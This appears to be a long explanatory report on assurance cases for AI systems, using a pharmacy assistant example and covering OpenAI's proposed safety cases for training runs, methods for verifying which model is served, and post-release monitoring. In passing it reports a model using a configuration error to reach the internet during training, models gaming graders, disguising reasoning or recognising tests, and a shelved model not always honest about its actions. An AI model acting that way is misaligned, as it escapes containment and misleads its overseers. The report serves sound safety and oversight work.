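| 4. Model learning | A candidate model, and test results from development | A trained classifier that meets the target on the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | Evidence about inputs that were not in the training data | Error counts on questions the developers have never seen |
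| 6. Deployment | The component inside the full system, and integration tests | Tests that the app really passes the message on when every pharmacist is busy |

The second stage is probably the easiest to get wrong, because the team has to turn an ordinary sentence into something a model can be scored on. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The model draws boxes around objects, so this becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A model could satisfy this rule and still be unsafe if the car's braking software needs tighter boxes. The team therefore has to justify the rule as well as test the model against it.

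Findings at one stage can also send the team back to an earlier one. If verification finds that the pharmacy's classifier misses questions in Polish, the team may have to collect more data or change a requirement that the classifier can't meet. Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to set less demanding requirements for the model where a human or conventional software would catch its errors, as long as the team accounts for people's tendency to trust automated output. If the owner later removes the human check, the part of the argument that relied on it no longer holds.

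AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given, so a perfect AMLAS case can rest on the wrong requirements. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. The chain could follow the method closely for its classifier. For the assistant, it can follow the order of work but not most of the detail, because the chain didn't choose the original training data and can't list every kind of input.

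### A case for the pharmacy assistant

The chain's top claim is that the assistant doesn't reveal one customer's records to another. The context gives the exact version of the weights, instructions and filter, says that customers use their own accounts, and defines a record as a name, address, order or prescription. The engineers then list the routes by which a record could get into a reply, and argue about each one:

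- The weights reveal little about any one customer's old conversations. The evidence is the provider's record of differentially private training, with ε = 1 for each customer.
- The order tool returns only orders that belong to the signed-in account. Engineers have tested this permission check, which is ordinary code and runs whatever the model asks for.
- The leaflet search contains no customer records. A reviewer has inspected the documents.

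The outgoing filter sits behind all three routes. It compares each reply with a list of customers' details and deletes the reply if it contains someone else's details. In a test, it caught all 1,000 planted records. Testers also tried 3,000 times to get another person's details out of the complete assistant and never succeeded.

The first sub-claim is worded as "little" rather than "nothing", so the chain depends on the filter to cover the difference. The managers might not have noticed this dependence from a folder of separate test reports.

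Suppose an engineer then points out that the app saves replies to common questions and reuses them to cut costs. A reply that greets one customer by name and mentions her prescription could go to the next person who asks the same question. The filter would have passed that reply when the assistant wrote it, because the details belonged to the customer who was asking. This route is missing from the list and none of the evidence covers it, so even if no one has found a leak, the top claim lacks adequate support until the chain stops saving such replies or tests a rule that excludes them.

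### Which evidence survives a change

Each item of evidence depends on certain parts of the system and certain facts about how people use it. Let D be the set of things an item depends on and M the set of things a change modifies. The item survives if the two sets have nothing in common:

D ∩ M = ∅

If they overlap, the owner has to decide whether the old test is still the right one. "Repeat" in the table means it is, so the engineers can run it again on the changed system. "No longer applies" means even a perfect score on the old test wouldn't support the claim, so they need different evidence.

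Each row of the table describes one hypothetical change on its own: the chain replaces its list-matching filter with a small language model, fine-tunes the assistant on newer conversations, adds pharmacists' past answers to the search, or opens the app to carers who manage orders for relatives.

| Change | Training record | Attempts to extract records | Order tool tests | Document inspection | Filter tests |
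|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Survives | Repeat | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New filter | Survives | Repeat | Survives | Survives | No longer applies |
| Fine-tuned weights | Survives for old records only | Repeat | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New retrieval data | Survives | Repeat | Survives | Repeat | Survives |
| New user group | Survives | No longer applies | No longer applies | Survives | No longer applies |

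The attempts to extract records are the most direct evidence for the top claim, but they test the whole assistant, so they go out of date soonest and need new work after every change. The tests of the order tool don't cover the weights or the search, but they remain valid through four of the five changes. An owner who expects to change a system often therefore has good reason to put important limits in separate, conventional code, where the evidence lasts longer.

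Fine-tuning on newer conversations leaves the privacy guarantee for the older ones intact. But customers who appear only in the newer conversations need their own guarantee, and without one the chain can no longer include the sub-claim for them.

The new filter needs different tests because it can fail in different ways. The old filter compared text with a list, so planting names from the list was a fair test. The new one is a language model, which might let an address through because the reply describes it as fictional, and the old test didn't cover that case.

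Opening the app to carers invalidates the most of the assurance case, even though the weights and instructions stay the same. A daughter caring for her father is now allowed to see his prescription, so the permission tests check a rule that is wrong for her, the filter deletes replies it should pass, and the testers would count correct behaviour as a leak. The top claim also needs rewriting, perhaps as "the assistant reveals a record only to its owner and to carers the owner has authorised".

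Any "Survives" entry in the table is only as reliable as the engineers' list of what the evidence depends on. Suppose the new instructions require the assistant to spell out addresses letter by letter for customers with poor sight. A filter that looks for whole words would miss those addresses, and the old filter tests would no longer be adequate. Repeating the attempts on the complete assistant partly guards against this kind of mistake.

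### Cases that reopen themselves

A table like this helps only when somebody knows a change has happened. Safety engineers have proposed dynamic safety cases, which stay connected to data from the system in service. The owner attaches a measurable indicator to a claim and sets a threshold. When the indicator crosses the threshold, software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as open, and a named person has to repair the argument or restrict the system.

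For the pharmacy chain, one useful indicator is the number of replies the filter deletes each week because they contain another customer's details. Each deletion means that one of the routes behind the filter has failed, although no customer saw the reply. The chain can therefore reopen a sub-claim before any details leak.

A lower threshold catches more real increases but causes more false alarms. Suppose the filter normally deletes about two such replies a week, independently of one another. With a threshold of ten, false alarms would almost never occur, but if the true rate tripled to six a week, the alarm would go off in only about 8 percent of weeks. A threshold of six would catch the tripled rate in about 55 percent of weeks and cause a false alarm roughly once every 60 weeks. For a privacy claim, the lower threshold seems well worth the extra work.

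Dynamic cases still depend on someone choosing the right indicator. The count of deleted replies would not have revealed the problem with saved replies, because those replies did not meet the filter's criteria for deletion.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, concerns models still in training. The company had just paused training of its most capable models because one had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

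OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any such run on a frontier model continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. The documentation would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the team would review its datasets and adjust the graders so that the model doesn't learn to get high scores by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and should set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning,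 because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to disguise it.

For containment, the team would strengthen the isolated environments in which models run, and use versions of the model from partway through training to attack those environments. It would also store records of the agents' activity where nobody could alter them. Monitoring would have to catch as much known misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

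Another member of staff would then write a dissent report identifying flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team would have to respond. According to 卜, the case would then go to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case is valid. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. This is close to a dynamic safety case, except that people have to notice the problem and connect it to the argument themselves.

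The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They therefore don't directly help the pharmacy with a new filter. In November, however, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before it moved to outside customers.

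In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, about the reliance on enumerating risks. The pharmacy's list of routes could also be incomplete, but its engineers can look for missing routes by reading the app's code. Nobody can use this method to find everything a very capable model might try.

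### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about safety cases is confirmation bias. People who write a case for a system they want to launch tend to look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. Britain's air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined their work. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer.

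OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes respond directly to this problem, but the dissenters and the leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. Outsiders can help more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026 and describes their work as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

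Critics also object that a case can look rigorous without including an estimate of how likely its conclusion is to be true. Suppose the chain is 95 percent sure of its sub-claim about each of the four routes to a leak, counting saved replies. If all four sub-claims must hold, its confidence that they do could be as low as 80 percent, or about 81 percent if the doubts are independent. The filter should raise the figure, but nobody has measured by how much, and nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of a fifth route. Defenders usually reply that made-up probabilities would be worse than none, and that readers can at least see from the structure which claims are backed by measurements. That is a fair reason to leave numbers out, but without them two careful reviewers can read the same case and disagree about whether to launch, and nothing in the document will settle it.

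The third objection is that organisations often write the argument after they have made the decision. AMLAS is meant to prevent this by having the team build the case alongside the component, and OpenAI's guidelines require a case before a training run starts or continues. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after it published the guidelines. That left very little time to write a case, have a colleague criticise it and answer the criticism, unless the work was already well advanced.

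There is little direct evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which shows that people can use the method, but not that they launched fewer unsafe systems as a result. Regulators have long used safety cases, but the effect is hard to isolate because the industries that require them also have strict inspection, thorough accident investigation and extensive engineering experience. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public as the company released its proposal, doesn't settle the question either. thezvi recounts that the model did badly on alignment tests and was not always honest about what it had done, which is a reason to hold back a release even without a formal case.

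A fairer test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a system with known faults, but give only one group an assurance case. If the group with the case found more faults, that would support using assurance cases. If it approved the system more often without finding more faults, the case would have mainly persuaded reviewers.

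## Checking that the served model is the tested model

The pharmacy chain's assurance case specifies an exact version of the weights, but those weights run on the provider's machines and the chain sees only the replies. If the provider switches versions without telling anyone, the chain's engineers won't know to repeat their tests. A provider can use hashes, signatures, registries and hardware attestation to link its test results to the model it serves. Customers who don't want to rely on the provider's claims can run statistical tests on the replies or ask for a cryptographic proof, which takes much more computation.

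### How test results come loose

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, but providers often sell access through an alias, a name they can reassign to a different version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. A shop that tested deepseek-chat at the start and kept using the name would soon have been running a model it had never tested.

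DeepSeek listed those releases in its public notes. A silent update is a change in served behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date. The weights may stay the same, as when a provider tightens a filter or gives the model less time to reason. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

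Companies that host other developers' models may quantise them, storing the weights at lower precision. A provider may send some requests to a smaller model when demand is high, and may redirect a retired model's name to a successor. Two services can behave differently even when they run identical weights. For example, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service, filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own service does not, so test results from one may not hold for the other.

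### Hashes, signatures, registries and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint (256 bits for the common SHA-256). Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The owner hashes the weights file before testing and records the fingerprint in the test report. Before serving, the loading software hashes the file again and does not start if the fingerprints differ.

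A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how much they differ, since rounding one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link between tests and service in their sample, and say it lets an evaluator verify that the served version is the tested one. That holds only if Replicate runs the version with the stated hash. A published hash doesn't prove to customers which file produced a given reply, because they can't hash a model on someone else's machine.

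Hashing only the weights also misses changes to the rest of the system. If one of the chain's engineers deletes the instruction to offer customers a pharmacist, the hash of the weights stays the same. The owner should hash each part separately, including the instructions, filter, search documents, tool definitions, routing rules and sampling settings, and then hash the list of results. If the combined hash changes, the engineers can compare the separate hashes to find which part changed, then look up which evidence depends on it. If routing sends requests to several snapshots, the log also needs to record which one answered each request.

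A digital signature links a hash to whoever approved it. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but the model in the file may still be faulty. Old versions keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known fault unless the loading software also checks a list of currently approved versions.

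A model registry can hold that list. Each entry links a snapshot's hash to its test report, the date, the person who approved it and its current status. People fill in these entries, so someone can still attach the wrong report by mistake. Hashing the report as well, and letting staff add entries but never rewrite them, makes later tampering easier to detect.

The public record for GPT-5 doesn't show which snapshot produced the published safety results. OpenAI's safety document gives results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07.

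Hardware attestation gives a customer evidence of which software a machine is running. Some processors can run software in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The chip hashes the software as it starts. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, using a key the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old answer. If the software also hashes the model's weights as it loads them, the signed report can cover them too.

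A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved software and weights, as long as the chip's protections hold. To know that a particular reply came from that machine, the customer also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Attestation is still better than a receipt signed by the provider, which Song describes as a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

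### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of this link is public. They scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on versioning, changelogs, differences between chatbots and developer services, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44 percent, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. (Cohere got 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.)

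| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
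| Lets an outsider link served output to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and it does so only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots. Eight providers keep a changelog, but only three describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (three is the scorecard's figure, though the text gives four at one point). None of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and a developer service discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

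The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks. The formal criterion requires only a public way to match a response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. But in explaining the score, Abraham and Bucknall also ask for a way to verify that the served weights, instructions and filters are the evaluated ones, which a closed provider could hardly offer without attestation or a cryptographic proof. The seven providers that don't publish a map from aliases to snapshots have less excuse, because it would take only one web page.

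Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate) on four questions of their own. Six hosts scored three out of four and Fireworks scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers independently. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a company would get no credit for an excellent private registry. Abraham and Bucknall therefore say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Meta's service was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered its score.

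### Comparing replies with a reference

A customer can look for changes without the provider's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the service. For a model with released weights, the reference can be a copy on the customer's own machine. The test then measures how similar the replies are, by counting the positions at which two of them contain the same token (the fragments in which a language model produces text). The statistic combines three averages:

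D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 · S(reference, service)

S is the average similarity between two replies from the named sources. If both sources have the same distribution of replies, D should be close to zero. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the customer can randomly split all the replies into two groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than 95 percent of the values from these random splits, the customer treats the sources as different.

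Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. In simulations with quantised and watermarked models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps within Meta's Llama family.

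The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints across nine hosts in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one host's version of one Llama model. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as faithful and set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, so they could expect fewer than one false alarm. The test flagged 11 endpoints (35 percent), including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this in the paper and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

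These figures are two years old, and a difference isn't necessarily a fault. The distance between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how far apart they scored on a coding test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model. It also warns that a pass doesn't certify that a model is served faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

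The pharmacy chain has no public reference for its rented, fine-tuned model. The chain can save several hundred replies while it tests the assistant and compare new replies with them every week. This would reveal many changes, but it would not detect a wrong snapshot that the provider had served from the beginning.

### Tracking output probabilities

Some services return each token along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values. They then average each token's log probability over two periods and use the mean difference across all the tokens as the test statistic. A token that averaged −1.20 in the first period and −1.45 in the second contributes a difference of 0.25. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model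 has not changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size.

The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the equality test with 10 replies per prompt was reliable only when half of the weights were deleted. Checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the equality test. Both methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model very little.

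The team monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with released weights. Differences in monitoring time don't explain this imbalance, since the endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI showed one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of observation, while the other hosts showed 36 in about 33. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

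The method can't tell whether a detected change came from new weights, new hidden instructions or new serving software. It also works only on services that return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 percent of the reachable endpoints did. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompt "x" and always answer it from an old copy of the model. Both kinds of test are therefore better at catching careless providers than those trying to avoid detection.

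### Proving that a model produced a reply

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a hash-like fingerprint that also allows proofs about them. It then runs the model, records every intermediate value and constructs a proof that these values follow from the committed weights and the customer's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

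Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone verify such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a short formula. This halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false total almost certainly leads to an inconsistency. Proofs of other operations use tables of permitted inputs and outputs. The prover has to process every intermediate value in arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly, so proving takes far more computation than running the model.

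Two systems from November 2026 show the current overhead of such checks. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with academic and industry partners. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the other figures come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The two sources measure overhead against different baselines, so their figures don't show which system is more efficient.

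| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Cost relative to running the model | about 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
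| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, whereas FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A million such proofs a day would cost $64,000, but a customer can ask for proofs of a random sample after the replies have arrived. Proofs for 30 replies would cost about $2. If a provider sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that all 30 replies came from the right model is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. However, Sable's proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

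The more serious problem is that both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model. Ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the software and the batch, so a proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same answer. Sable's whole-number version and the original agree on the most likely token at 86.3 percent of positions. For FlashProve, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and the pharmacy would have to run its dosing tests on that version.

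By default, FlashProve's proof checks only one generated token per request, although it can check every token against a looser standard. Sable's proof covers every token, the random selection of tokens and the rule for ending the reply.

Song tries to avoid whole-number arithmetic by proving randomly chosen blocks of the original computation, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider would be very unlikely to pass even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. But at this default setting, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Reducing the tolerance to 10 percent takes 691 samples. Song is an independent researcher working alone, and the main demonstration needed 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

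Song's commitment includes hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing tokens, so it covers more of the deployed system than a commitment to the weights alone. It wouldn't cover the pharmacy's own filter and search. A proof that a committed model produced a reply also doesn't show that the model passed any tests, so the registry still has to link the commitment to the test report.

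### When a change should be disclosed

Abraham and Bucknall argue that laws and codes of practice refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. They propose three triggers:

- **Capability:** A change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses or introduces a dangerous capability. The provider must repeat the full evaluation.
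- **Drift:** Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component:** The provider changes its instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). It must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

The thresholds are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. A method that detects one step of fine-tuning would cause constant alerts if every detected difference counted as drift. Providers might also keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its behaviour on other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem.

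Outsiders may not be allowed to check. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, Cohere explicitly and the other five through broader bans on building competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

The component trigger is probably the most useful for the pharmacy chain, because the provider knows when it has edited its instructions and doesn't need to measure anything first. The chain could put this trigger in its contract now, along with a requirement to report changes to the weights. It could also ask for notice before a change takes effect, so that its engineers have time to repeat the tests.

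## Finding failures after release

Once the pharmacy chain's assistant is released, customers will ask it questions that nobody thought to test, and some of its answers will be wrong. The chain might learn of a fault from its own monitoring, a complaint or an outside researcher. Its engineers need to establish whether the fault is real, how much harm it could do and how far it extends before they try to repair it.

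### From first signal to confirmed defect

Suppose a small program compares the doses in the assistant's replies with the leaflets and flags any mismatch for staff to review. It normally flags about 100 of every 50,000 replies, mostly harmless ones in which the assistant repeats a dose from a customer's old prescription. One Tuesday it flags 130 of 50,000, and about 30 of those concern a children's paracetamol syrup that comes in two strengths. When a parent has the stronger bottle, the assistant sometimes gives the volume for the weaker one, which is about twice the right dose.

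The engineers first try to reproduce the fault. They restore the same snapshot, instructions, retrieved leaflets and sampling settings, because any of these could be the cause. A single correct reply proves little, because the fault may appear only some of the time. If it appears in 20 percent of attempts, the probability that n attempts all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, so the engineers need 14 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They then change one thing at a time. If the fault disappears when they supply the right leaflet by hand, the search is probably fetching the wrong one.

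A severity rating should account for the possible harm, the number of people exposed and whether someone could trigger the fault on purpose. A double dose for a child is serious enough for the chain to immediately send all questions about the syrup to a pharmacist, even though it appeared in only 30 of 50,000 replies (0.06 percent). If the system greets a thousand customers in the wrong language, the fix can wait until the following week.

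The engineers look for related cases involving other medicines with two strengths, other languages and other ways of asking. They search saved replies for the first occurrence, which is often close to the change that caused the fault, and for customers who need a warning. They should also read some unflagged replies about the syrup, in case the program missed any faulty ones.

Finally, the engineers turn the confirmed defect into a test that they run before every later change. The test specifies the question, the settings, the right answer, the number of attempts and how many failures the chain will accept. Several variants of the question are better than one, because a repair might work only for one wording. Until the repair is in place, the assurance case can't support the claim that every dose matches the leaflet.

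### Changes in inputs, outputs and correct answers

Flags can rise even when the model hasn't changed. Drift is a gradual or sudden departure from the conditions under which engineers tested a system. To find out what changed, the chain can ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every night and compare the results with those from live traffic.

| What has changed | Example | What the engineers see |
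|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hay fever season brings more questions about antihistamines. | The mix of live questions shifts, but replies to the fixed questions stay the same. |
| Outputs | After an update, the assistant stops mentioning the maximum daily dose. | Replies to the fixed questions change. |
| Correct answer | A manufacturer lowers the dose for young children. | Replies stay the same but no longer match the current leaflet. |

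Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of questions in category i when the chain tested the assistant, and pᵢ is the share now. If antihistamine questions rise from 10 to 20 percent and all other questions form a single category, the index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. The index can't show whether the replies got worse, because the assistant may handle antihistamine questions well.

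Changes in the correct answer are the hardest to detect, because someone has to know the new answer. The pharmacy is lucky to have leaflets for this, though it must replace old ones promptly. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Their report for NIST draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report catalogues unsolved problems and doesn't set a standard that the chain could follow. Workshop participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when to act on a deviation, but the report doesn't supply any.

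### What an alarm catches

The chain can at least calculate a threshold for its own flags. If each of n replies has the same probability p of a flag, independently of the others, the expected number of flags and the standard deviation are

mean = np = 50,000 × 0.002 = 100

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) ≈ 10

Tuesday's count of 130 is therefore three standard deviations above normal. If nothing had changed, a count that high would occur about once in 400 days. One false alarm a year is tolerable, but if the chain sets 20 of these alarms for different medicines and languages, it can expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

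A threshold of 130 flags a day is slow to reveal small changes. If the flag rate rises by a tenth, to 110 a day, the alarm goes off on only about one day in 30. Weekly totals work better because chance variation grows more slowly than the total. The normal weekly count is 700, with a standard deviation of about 26. A weekly threshold of 780, again three standard deviations above normal, would catch the same rise in more than a third of weeks.

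Totals can also hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose 500 of the daily requests are in Polish and normally produce one flag. If the Polish rate increases tenfold, the total rises only from 100 to 109. A separate count for Polish would make the problem obvious. Engineers can also miss slow changes if they keep updating the baseline they compare against. If they reset it every week and flags rise by 5 percent a week, the rate doubles in about 14 weeks, probably without triggering an alarm.

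The calculation also assumes that flags are independent. One customer who sends the same question 30 times can set off the alarm alone, so the engineers should read the flagged replies before drawing conclusions from the count.

The alarm's worst limitation is that it counts only what the checking program recognises. If the assistant stops warning customers not to take two products that both contain paracetamol, every dose still matches its leaflet and the count stays at 100. The chain therefore also needs pharmacists to read a random sample of unflagged replies. If they find no errors in 300 replies, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate among unflagged replies is below about 1 percent. Sampling is much less precise than the automatic count, but it can find errors that nobody has written a program to detect.

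### Logs and their privacy cost

To investigate the syrup, the engineers needed the customer's words, the reply, the retrieved leaflet, the tool calls, the settings and the hashes of all the components in use. These records may be in different places. The provider knows which snapshot produced the reply, while the chain holds the search results and orders. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. A shared request number would let the chain's engineers match the records, if the contract requires the provider to keep its share of them.

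The same log is a detailed collection of customers' health questions, and someone who steals it can read them without having to trick the assistant. Removing names reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a rare prescription and a delivery time may be enough to identify a person. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that timestamps and activity details in incident reports about AI agents could help outsiders identify users. They also note that companies may not be legally able to share activity logs without consent.

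The chain could keep full conversations for 30 days, restrict access to a few named engineers, and afterwards keep only the flagged replies and a random 1 percent of the rest. Older faults would then be harder to trace. If the checking program had missed the syrup fault, which affected 30 replies a day, the random sample would contain about one case every three days. The chain could still estimate how common the fault had been, but it could no longer find most of the parents who received a wrong dose.

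Customers can fill some of the gaps by sending in a bad reply and giving staff permission to read it. But complaints are poor evidence of how common a fault is. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints also miss errors that customers don't notice, as when a parent believes a reply that gives the wrong dose.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

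Even a company with extensive monitoring can take weeks to find a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and hardware configuration used to serve the models, so checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed any of them.

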